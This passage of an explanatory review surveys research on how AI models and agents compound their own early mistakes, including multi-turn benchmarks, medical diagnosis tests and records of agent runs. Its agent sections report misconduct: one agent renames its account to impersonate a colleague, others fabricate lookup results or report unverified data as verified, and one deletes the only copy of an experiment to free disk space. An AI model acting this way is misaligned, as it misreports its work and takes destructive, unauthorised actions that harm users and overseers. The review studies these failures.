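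Armstrong removed this direction to test whether it causes the coupling. Across a range of the model's layers, he replaced the part of each point that lay along the direction with a typical value from ordinary text. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. When he removed a randomly chosen direction instead, at least 75% remained in the instruction-trained models, and usually nearly all of it did. So answers about chess and politicians influence later answers largely through the same direction.

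However, the direction may not represent commitment to any particular belief. Even when it was removed in the least disruptive way, three small models reversed between 22% and 40% of their answers to questions asked with no earlier answer to influence them. Armstrong infers that the direction partly represents a general tendency to answer yes or no. The belief that each customer brings in $120 of profit contains much more than a "Yes", so removing the direction might leave that belief in place.

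The experiment also inserted every first answer, limited answers to one word and gave the models no room to reason. An adviser writes several paragraphs to support a recommendation, which might make a model more likely to stick to it or give the model more chances to notice a mistake.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied longer sequences with a task so simple that most of the models they tested almost never failed the first step. The context contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

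If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. In practice, the models became less accurate as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

The decline could have come from the context's growing length rather than its content. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got that turn wrong, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

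The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore different from carrying one wrong figure forward, as the shop's assistant does with the $120. It suggests that one mistake in a conversation may also make new ones more likely.

Larger models were more accurate after long histories that contained no errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 in that condition, but self-conditioning still made them less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

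Thinking before answering made a bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning first were about equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may make models less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The models also worked on each turn independently, and the reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

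This is encouraging for assistants that reason before they answer, but recalculating helps only if the assistant starts from accurate figures. The shop's assistant would find the $45 if it recalculated from the campaign results, but would arrive at $120 again if it went back to the owner's first message.

Asking models to check their previous total on every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the longer replies soon filled their context and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

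### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent acts by writing calls, which are short commands to software. When a call fails, the software usually returns an error message, which is direct evidence that the call did not work. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether that message makes an agent less likely to repeat the call.

Gumaan tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, measuring how likely each was to write a particular faulty call before and after the call and its error message were added to the context. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of choosing the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always wrote their most likely next token, they reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases after the addition and in none before it.

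To check whether the models had misunderstood the error messages, Gumaan replaced each message with an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. The mere presence of the call in the context accounted for 83% of the increase. In a second set of tests, on repairing computer programs, the error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but the tendency to copy was far stronger.

Telling the models not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, because the models still had the description but no longer had the exact text to copy.

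These results may not apply to the much larger models behind most assistants. When Gumaan compared two models from the same family, the effect was weaker in the larger one. Two of the six models tested never reproduced a faulty call exactly. Extrapolating from a line fitted to all six suggests that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. Gumaan advises against relying on it.

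### After a first violation

A first answer can also break a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and gave them an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers. If a model recommended an uncertified supplier, the researchers neutrally asked it to double-check.

Kimi K2.5 switched to a certified supplier 62% of the time when it had broken the rule without any pressure from the employee, but 20% of the time when it had done so after one kind of pressure. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the more an agent has committed to a position, the longer it keeps that position. They found a similar pattern in some rule-following answers. When challenged, DeepSeek V3.2 kept to the rule 25% of the time if nobody had pressed it earlier, but 95% of the time if it had already resisted pressure.

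The drop from 62% to 20% overstates the effect of pressure, because the conversations behind the 20% figure also contained a standing instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked. With that instruction and no pressure, Kimi recovered 50% of the time, so 50% is the fairer baseline. The samples are also small, since the researchers ran each condition 25 times and only the runs that began with a violation count toward recovery.

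Results for other models were mixed under the same standing instruction. Llama 4 Maverick recovered in 75% of cases without pressure, but in at most 33% after each kind of pressure with reported results. Gemma 4 31B was more likely to recover after most kinds of pressure than without pressure.

Kimi may have repeated its answer because of the employee's message, which was still in the context when the model double-checked, rather than because of its own first answer. Deleting the message while keeping the answer would distinguish these explanations. Kimi also ran with its reasoning mode off, so the result may not hold with it on.

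A more specific challenge worked much better. When the user pointed out that the regulation required a certified supplier, Kimi changed its recommendation every time. The shop owner might therefore get further by pointing out that the results show $45 of profit per customer than by asking "Are you sure?", but the owner would have to notice the discrepancy first.

### Correcting someone else's mistake

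Models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error alone in their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this gap by placing identical mistakes in one or the other. If a model corrects the user's mistake, it must have the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

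Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer after their own error than after a user's. With a drop of that size, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28% of the time after its own.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. Developers often train models on polished answers, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. In five common collections of such data, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind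 spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

The 64.5% figure doesn't show how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors. Their placement also differed. The model's own error came partway through its reply, while the user's error came just before the model started a new reply. Models may be more likely to disagree at the start of a reply than in the middle. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to catch, and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, possibly because they didn't know the right answer to the rest.

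In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to check their earlier work, which is closer to what a doubtful user might do. They put a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning on 30 arithmetic problems. In one version, the error appeared only in that reasoning. In another, a user message repeated it word for word. The table shows how often each model explicitly rejected the error.

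| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Also in a user message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% |

The changes for the last three models could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tried presenting the error as a tool's output or a stored memory, and tested some of the models on logic puzzles. The most effective label produced a statistically significant increase in the rate of explicit correction in ten of the twelve combinations of model and subject, with gains of 23 to 93 points.

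The two versions differ in the prominence of the claim as well as its source, because one repeats the error in a separate message. In a further test with Qwen2.5 72B, part of the gain came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, and the rest came from labelling it as someone else's.

Models that failed to reject the error often still reached the right final answer because they recalculated the faulty step without mentioning it. The outside label therefore revealed more errors without making the final answers more accurate. Failing to mention the correction is a minor fault in an arithmetic test, but it could matter a great deal to the shop owner. An assistant that silently started using $45 might advise against the fourth campaign but leave the owner convinced that the first three had made money. The owner could then take the same plan to another lender or adviser.

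The leniency extends beyond arithmetic. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to judge an action as safer or more correct when it appears to be their own.

### Removing the old replies

If a model's earlier replies cause its later errors, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate running total for longer when its context included only the most recent turns. This fix suits the task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

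*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested similar cuts on real user conversations. Replacing the assistant's past replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the next reply with about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of users' messages made sense without the rest of the conversation. The study also found that errors in old replies sometimes spread to new ones ("context pollution").

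A shorter context can still preserve the mistake. A one-sentence summary of the shop's conversation might record that the first campaign was profitable and omit the $70 and $45 figures that show it wasn't. Deleting everything about a failure can be worse. When Gumaan removed the failed call and its error message, exact repeats of the call became 2.6 times as common, because the agent faced the same situation again with no record of the failure.

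The shop owner could run into the same problem in a new conversation by repeating the loosely worded $120 figure. It would be safer to paste in the campaign results without the assistant's comments and ask how much each campaign made or lost. The owner could also present the old verdict as somebody else's claim and ask the model to check it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models adopted a false claim presented this way at most 3.3% of the time, but that resistance disappeared when they were instructed to trust the claim without checking it.

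## Simulated conversations in which the facts arrive gradually

Language models often answer before they have the facts they need. Some correct the mistake once the missing facts arrive, while others keep building on it. Researchers study this by giving a model a problem with a known answer in parts over several turns. These tests are relevant to three steps in the shop's story: the assistant's wrong first advice, its continued reliance on the premise behind that advice, and its failure to use contrary evidence. The simulated users never spend money on an answer, so the tests can't show how a mistake increases a user's risk.

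*Premature commitment* means giving a full answer or plan before getting the information needed for it. The shop's assistant does this when it recommends advertising without asking whether the $120 is revenue or profit.

### A problem in five pieces

The claim that models don't recover from a wrong start comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). In one math problem from the paper, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

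The researchers split the problem into pieces like these:

1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

If a model answers after the fourth piece, its answer will probably be three hours. The fifth piece makes that answer wrong, so the model has to withdraw it.

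Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test was not told that more pieces were coming. It could answer any number of times, and the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. A wrong early answer therefore carried no penalty in itself if the model later gave the right one.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 problems of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each problem ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. They report that average performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% when the pieces arrived one at a time, and that models lost an average of 39% of their single-turn scores across the six tasks. The 39% is the safer figure because their detailed results support it. The 90% can't be an average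 over all six tasks, since even the best model averaged only about 78% on them with the full instruction.

Two checks help explain the drop. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording was not the main problem. When two models received a document to translate a few sentences at a time, translation quality did not drop. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, but the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer, as does the profit per customer in the shop example.

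### A loss of reliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become less able to solve a problem, or that it solves the problem less consistently. Laban and Hayashi separate these possibilities with two measures, calculated from the ten runs of each problem:

- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the scores, which is roughly how well the model does in a good run.
- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

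If a model solves the snowball problem in six runs out of ten, scoring 100 for each success and 0 for each failure, its average is 60. Its aptitude, the score on its good runs, is 100, and its unreliability, the gap between its good and bad runs, is also 100. When the facts arrived gradually, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same problem averaged about 50 points. Models could often still find the answer, but they did so much less consistently.

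The timing of the first answer may be one reason. In the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when their first answer came in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder to solve.

Answers also grew longer as conversations went on. Even correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction, which Laban and Hayashi take as a sign that models had not discarded their earlier assumptions. In the summarising task, models paid less attention to documents from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations went to the newest documents, compared with 8% each for those from the second and third turns. The shop's test results would also be in the middle of the conversation by the time the owner asked about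 the house loan.

The two reasoning models in this study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, even though reasoning before answering had removed the effect of earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, which may have left more room for unsupported assumptions.

Repeating the facts gives the best evidence that the earlier conversation itself does harm. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks.

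| How GPT-4o received the facts | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with the earlier ones repeated | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6 |

Restating all the facts in a final message recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower after that message than after the single list, although both contained the same facts. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users who get stuck to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

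### A dispute over the cause

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the conversation fails because the model misunderstands what the user means. They consider early guessing a rational response to training, because developers reward helpfulness and often penalise evasive replies.

The simulated user in the snowball test never objects to a wrong answer. If the model's answer is three hours and the user replies only that snowballs melt, the model may treat the lack of an objection as approval and so handle the melting as an extra detail instead of a correction.

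Liu and colleagues express the idea as a sum over everything the user might mean:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | meaning) × P(meaning | conversation)

The first factor on the right is the model's skill at a clearly stated task, and the second is how accurately it interprets the user. Suppose a model interprets 70% of requests correctly and solves 95% of those. If a misunderstanding always leads to a wrong answer, the model succeeds about 67% of the time. More skill at the task can raise that to 70% at most.

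They conclude that larger models alone won't fix the problem, because no model can recover information the user has left out. They also point out that weak and strong models in Laban and Hayashi's results lost similar shares of their single-turn scores, all keeping between about half and two-thirds.

Misunderstanding explains a wrong first answer better than a wrong last one. By the end of a simulated conversation, the user has supplied every fact, and models did almost as well with those facts in a single list as with the original instruction. Restating all the facts should have left little doubt about what the user wanted, but GPT-4o still scored well below its result with the list. Misunderstanding may cause the first errors, but the earlier conversation seems to add to the problem.

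Liu and colleagues propose placing a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction, using guidelines learned from earlier failures. One guideline is to assume that users are not satisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it. They report that this substantially improved performance. However, the assistant then works from the rewritten instruction without its earlier answers. Both explanations predict that this would help, so the improvement doesn't show which is right.

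The shop contains both problems, since the assistant first misunderstood the $120 and then failed to use the $45, which was clear.

### When the request changes

Newer models cope better with some of these conversations. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine models in conversations where users could also change their minds. The researchers worked backwards from existing problems, so that each conversation ended with the original request and they could check the final answer. On the way there, the simulated user might:

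- reveal a new fact, such as being vegan when looking for a restaurant;
- correct a detail, such as replacing New York with Brooklyn;
- switch tasks, such as moving from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-5.5 solved. Each kind of change happened twice, so the last row involves six changes.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
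|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Facts revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The maths column covers 200 problems, but the others cover only 50 to 100, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower in maths when the facts arrived gradually. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.7 to 70.7 on problems from the same collection. The newer test may have been easier, because it spread the facts over three turns while the older one split each problem into as many pieces as possible. GPT-5.5 still struggled with search when the facts arrived gradually, dropping from 65% to 46%. Oddly, it did better when the user also made corrections and switched tasks, so the 46%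 may partly reflect chance.

The small losses after corrections are encouraging, because a correction requires the model to replace something it had accepted. But these users stated their corrections outright, while the shop's assistant has to detect the conflict without being told.

Task switches caused the most trouble in maths and database queries, and misunderstanding seems to be a large part of the reason there. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right at least 96% of the time after two new facts or two corrections, but only 82% after two switches. GPT-5.5 scored 65% on database queries after a switch. Restating the current request at every turn raised that to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when it received everything at once.

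The software results also show how much a test's rules can matter. GPT-5.1 repaired 72% of the programs when it received the whole task at once and none when the request kept changing. It often used all 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly to look through files. With the same limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 86% to 84%.

### Diagnoses that change as findings arrive

Medical cases test more directly whether a model will abandon a wrong belief, because a new finding can make an early diagnosis implausible. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on MINT, a benchmark they built from 1,035 written cases. They split each case into short pieces, such as the patient's history, examination and laboratory results, and revealed them in order.

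In one version, the model received the question and a list of possible diagnoses at the start. It was instructed to wait until it had enough information, but it could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other version, the question came only after all the findings, so the model could not commit to a diagnosis early. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

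| Model | First answer | Final answer | Question asked last | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 53.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 46.5% |

When they saw the question first, Claude gave no final answer in 22% of cases and Qwen2.5-3B gave none in 27%. The accuracy figures for first and final answers appear to leave those cases out.

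GPT-5-mini recovered almost completely from committing early. It went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in only 1.7%, and its final answers were about as accurate as when the question came last. Med42-70B, a model specialised for medicine, improved a great deal, but its final accuracy was still 11 points lower than when the question came last. The three smallest models in the table barely improved on their first answers or got worse.

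Those small models failed in different ways. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed its diagnosis in only 8% of cases, which looks like lock-in. OLMo-2-7B changed its diagnosis in 93% of cases, but the changes did not make it more accurate, because it went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

GPT-5-mini's results contradict the broad claim that models which take a wrong turn do not recover. But recovery was easier in this test than in Laban and Hayashi's study. The model only had to pick another diagnosis from a list, whereas a program built on a wrong assumption may need rewriting throughout. Its instructions also included a warning to wait for enough information. And GPT-5-mini is newer than the models in the 2025 study, so it may be better at revising.

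Even with that warning, models often answered too soon. Fang and colleagues found that more than half of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B answered almost every case after seeing only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in about 6% of cases.

Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an early answer. The researchers moved the same results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. It answered immediately in 75% of cases when the results came at turn 2, but in only 14% when they came in the middle and 8% when they came at the end. Judging by the published percentages, this comparison probably involved only 36 cases. Still, a table of advertising results might also prompt an early answer, because it contains precise numbers that appear to settle the question.

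A model may correct itself too late to help the user. GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5% of the MedQA cases and its final answer in 5.2%, so patients who left after the first answer and acted on it would have a wrong diagnosis more than four times as often as those who stayed for the final one. By the medical test's standard, the shop's assistant would count as recovered even if it found the right figure only after the third campaign.

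### When the first guess decides the questions

The simulated users described so far provide their facts regardless of what the model says. Doctors and business advisers usually have to ask for the facts, and an early guess can affect which questions they ask.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with two versions of a consultation about a three-week headache. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated.

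In one version, the model asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and changes in vision. The patient confirms the symptoms, and the model makes the right diagnosis. In the other, the model suspects a migraine or tension headache from the start. It asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, then diagnoses a tension headache. The patient answers every question, but the symptoms that would have exposed the mistake never come up. The example shows how such a failure can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

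In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models interviewed simulated patients who had one to four conditions at once, asking up to 20 questions. None of the models identified exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews.

To study how the opening symptoms affect diagnosis, the researchers created 195 simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice, once with each condition supplying the opening symptoms. It found the condition that opened the interview 65% of the time (95% interval 60% to 69%) and the other one 32% of the time (27% to 36%). Each condition opened one of the two interviews, so the gap can't be due to one being easier to diagnose. An open model, Gemma-4, showed a smaller gap, 58% against 41%.

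The effect could come from how a model interprets the evidence or from which evidence it collects. Kesmen and colleagues tested the second possibility in 216 interviews by four open models. After each question, they showed the transcript to a model in a fresh conversation and asked which conditions the evidence supported. This model listed the opening condition more often than an equally severe second condition, by 8 percentage points at the start of the interview and 16 by the end. It had no access to the interviewer's hypotheses, so the researchers attribute the growth to the interviewer's choice of questions.

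This evidence is weak on its own. The 95% intervals for the gap are 3 to 13 points at the start and 2 to 29 at the end, so it may not have grown. The reader also saw the opening complaint and could have given it too much weight.

A separate comparison gives firmer evidence that models ask poor questions. Kesmen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 and a decision tree, which follows a fixed procedure to choose each question, to interview patients with respiratory conditions. They gave each set of answers to the same statistical classifier. For patients with two conditions, the classifier named exactly the right pair 73% of the time from the answers the tree collected and 46% of the time from those GPT-5.6 collected, although GPT-5.6 had asked two to three times as many questions. The tree had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on similar patients, but the difference still shows that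 GPT-5.6 missed useful evidence.

Collecting more evidence would solve only part of the problem. When GPT-5.6 received the complete records of these patients, it identified both conditions exactly in 26% of cases, compared with 79% for the classifier. In another test, forcing it to keep asking questions after it would have stopped mostly added wrong diagnoses.

The opening condition in these interviews was real, so the model was not defending a false belief. The study is therefore more relevant to how a first guess shapes the search for evidence than to whether a model abandons a wrong guess. In the shop example, an assistant that believes each customer brings in $120 of profit has reason to ask about audiences and budgets, but little reason to ask what the owner earns on a sale.

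### Giving way to opinion

A model can also change its answer when it should keep it. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 1,035 cases from MINT. Seven models received all the findings and gave a diagnosis without seeing a list of options. The researchers then told each model that either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. The models received no new findings and could decline to answer.

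The table shows how often models replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, as a share of all cases.

| Model | Clinicians' opinion | Neighbours' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.5% | 4.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 1.2% |
| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| Med42-8B | 37.3% | 5.6% |

When GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one after receiving the clinicians' input, it adopted their suggestion 88% of the time. In another 4.2% of cases, it abandoned a correct diagnosis and declined to give one. The four models specialised for medicine gave way to clinicians most often. MedGemma-1.5-4B was among them, even though it had rarely changed its diagnosis when new findings arrived in MINT. The two tests used different answer formats, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that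 a model that rarely changes its diagnosis in response to new evidence can still defer to authority.

The messages from clinicians and neighbours in the main test also differed in wording, which may explain part of the larger gap there. The researchers then changed only the description of the source in a test with GPT-5-mini. Final accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians' opinion and 71.8% after the neighbours', so the source does matter.

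Some deference to clinicians is reasonable, since they may know something that the written case leaves out, and second opinions do catch mistakes. Fang and colleagues also described panels of five clinicians who disagreed. In a version that kept the earlier conversation fixed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62% when one of the five supported the correct diagnosis to 90% when four did. This increase doesn't show that the model can tell a sound opinion from a mistaken one, because simply following the majority helps when the majority is right.

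The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. An automated judge matched each written diagnosis to one of the original options, and two doctors who checked a sample confirmed only 69% of the matches it accepted. The researchers used the same judge after both kinds of advice, so the comparison between the two kinds should be more reliable than the exact percentages.

A good adviser has to revise their advice when the evidence changes, but not when someone merely disagrees. Testing only one of these can reward a model for the wrong behavior. A model that never changed its answer would resist every misleading opinion, and one that accepted every correction would do well whenever the correction was right. Measures of revision therefore need to count both failures to update on new evidence and changes made only because someone disagreed.

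In the shop example, the $45 figure should lead the assistant to abandon its plan. If the assistant uses that figure to advise against the house loan, and the owner replies that a marketing consultant is sure the campaigns are profitable, the assistant should ask which figures the consultant used. It should keep its advice unless those figures show a higher profit per customer or a lower cost of winning one.

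## Records of agents at work

Xu, Song and colleagues built a simulated software company for *TheAgentCompany* (2024) to test agents on office work. The complete record of one run shows how an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model went wrong. The agent was supposed to get the location of some code from a colleague, Alex Turner, then copy the code and start a server. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It then guessed two web addresses and tried two web searches, none of which worked. Next, it opened a private chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". It waited 81 turns for Turner to reply and was still waiting when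 the run ended after 22 minutes.

Wang and colleagues point out that the evidence against the agent's belief was on its screen. The directory showed the duplicate name, and the chat window showed Chen's name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside its own context. Clearing that context might have stopped the agent from waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

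Records like this one are useful for studying three steps in the shop's story: the model keeps relying on its premise, it doesn't use contrary evidence, and backing out becomes harder. They are less useful for studying how stakes rise, because most of the tasks have a fixed goal and no user who invests more as the work goes on.

### Ninety-five failed runs

The renamed account is only an illustration in Wang and colleagues' paper, not one of the 95 failed runs they counted. Those runs came from two public collections, and most show teams of agents answering research questions. Anthropic's Claude read each record in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, noting the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against that error, and what the agents did about it.

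The error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, it was a fabrication, such as the result of a lookup the agent never performed.

Contrary evidence appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify the team's work, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs the evidence was already there when the error first appeared, so a careful reading could have prevented the error.

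Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. This is partly because the researchers collected only failed runs, and a run whose error was removed might have succeeded and been left out.

The study has other limits. The agent systems, such as Magentic-One and MetaGPT, are old by late-2026 standards. The researchers did not have people check Claude's annotations systematically, but earlier human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed it within one step of their mark in 59% of those runs. In about 16 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have used the contrary evidence if they had been able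 to continue.

The sample also contains almost no lasting damage. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can overlook information available to them, but it can't show how hard the consequences are to reverse.

### After the first mistake

A collection that includes successful runs can show how often agents recover from mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on software repair, computer tasks in a text terminal, and biological data analysis. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, counting only those that were wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. They found such a mistake in 1,122 of the runs. AI judges then checked whether the agent acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning.

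| What happened after the first mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never solved the task | 69.5% |
| The agent kept acting without correcting the mistake | 72.6% |
| The agent never acknowledged the mistake | 38.5% |
| All three | 13.7% |

The full pattern is much less common than expected from the separate figures. If the three outcomes were unrelated, all three would still occur together in about 19% of runs (0.695 × 0.726 × 0.385).

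Agents failed differently in different kinds of work. In software repair, they missed the mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. Failing tests exposed errors the agents had missed, and passing tests confirmed the repairs. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Noticing a mistake made surprisingly little difference to whether agents recovered from it within each kind of work. In software repair, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they did not. An agent that notices a mistake has not necessarily found a way to fix it, but this comparison can't show that noticing is useless, since agents may be more likely to notice the mistakes that are hardest to repair.

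Most of the runs used five models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. The percentages therefore mainly describe models from 2025. The 102 runs on biological data used three Claude models, three GPT models and two Gemini models, with GPT-5.5 among the newest.

First mistakes did not always come early. In the failed software-repair runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for a benchmark, the median first mistake was at step 14, and the median run had 23 steps. In failed terminal runs, those medians were 7 and 24. Another 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, had no identifiable first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that built up gradually, so a single early error would not explain a large share of failures.

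Errors tended to follow one another. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's context make new ones more likely, could contribute to this, as could the tendency to keep following a dead-end search history. But a difficult task or a damaged file would also produce several errors in a row, and these records are not enough to separate the causes.

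### Mistakes that change the world

Bad advice normally does no damage until someone acts on it, which gives the user a chance to refuse. An agent can act without giving the user that chance. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as solved.

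AI judges found an irreversible, destructive action in only 3 to 14 of more than 1,000 solved runs, depending on the judge. Across all runs, one judge found 65 unsafe actions. It considered 75% of these actions irreversible, and the agents had acknowledged no risk for 97% of them.

An agent can also do damage by repeating an action that worked. If the confirmation for the shop's $6,000 campaign got lost, for example, the agent might assume that the purchase had failed and buy the campaign again. In *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle faults of this kind, simply trying again duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

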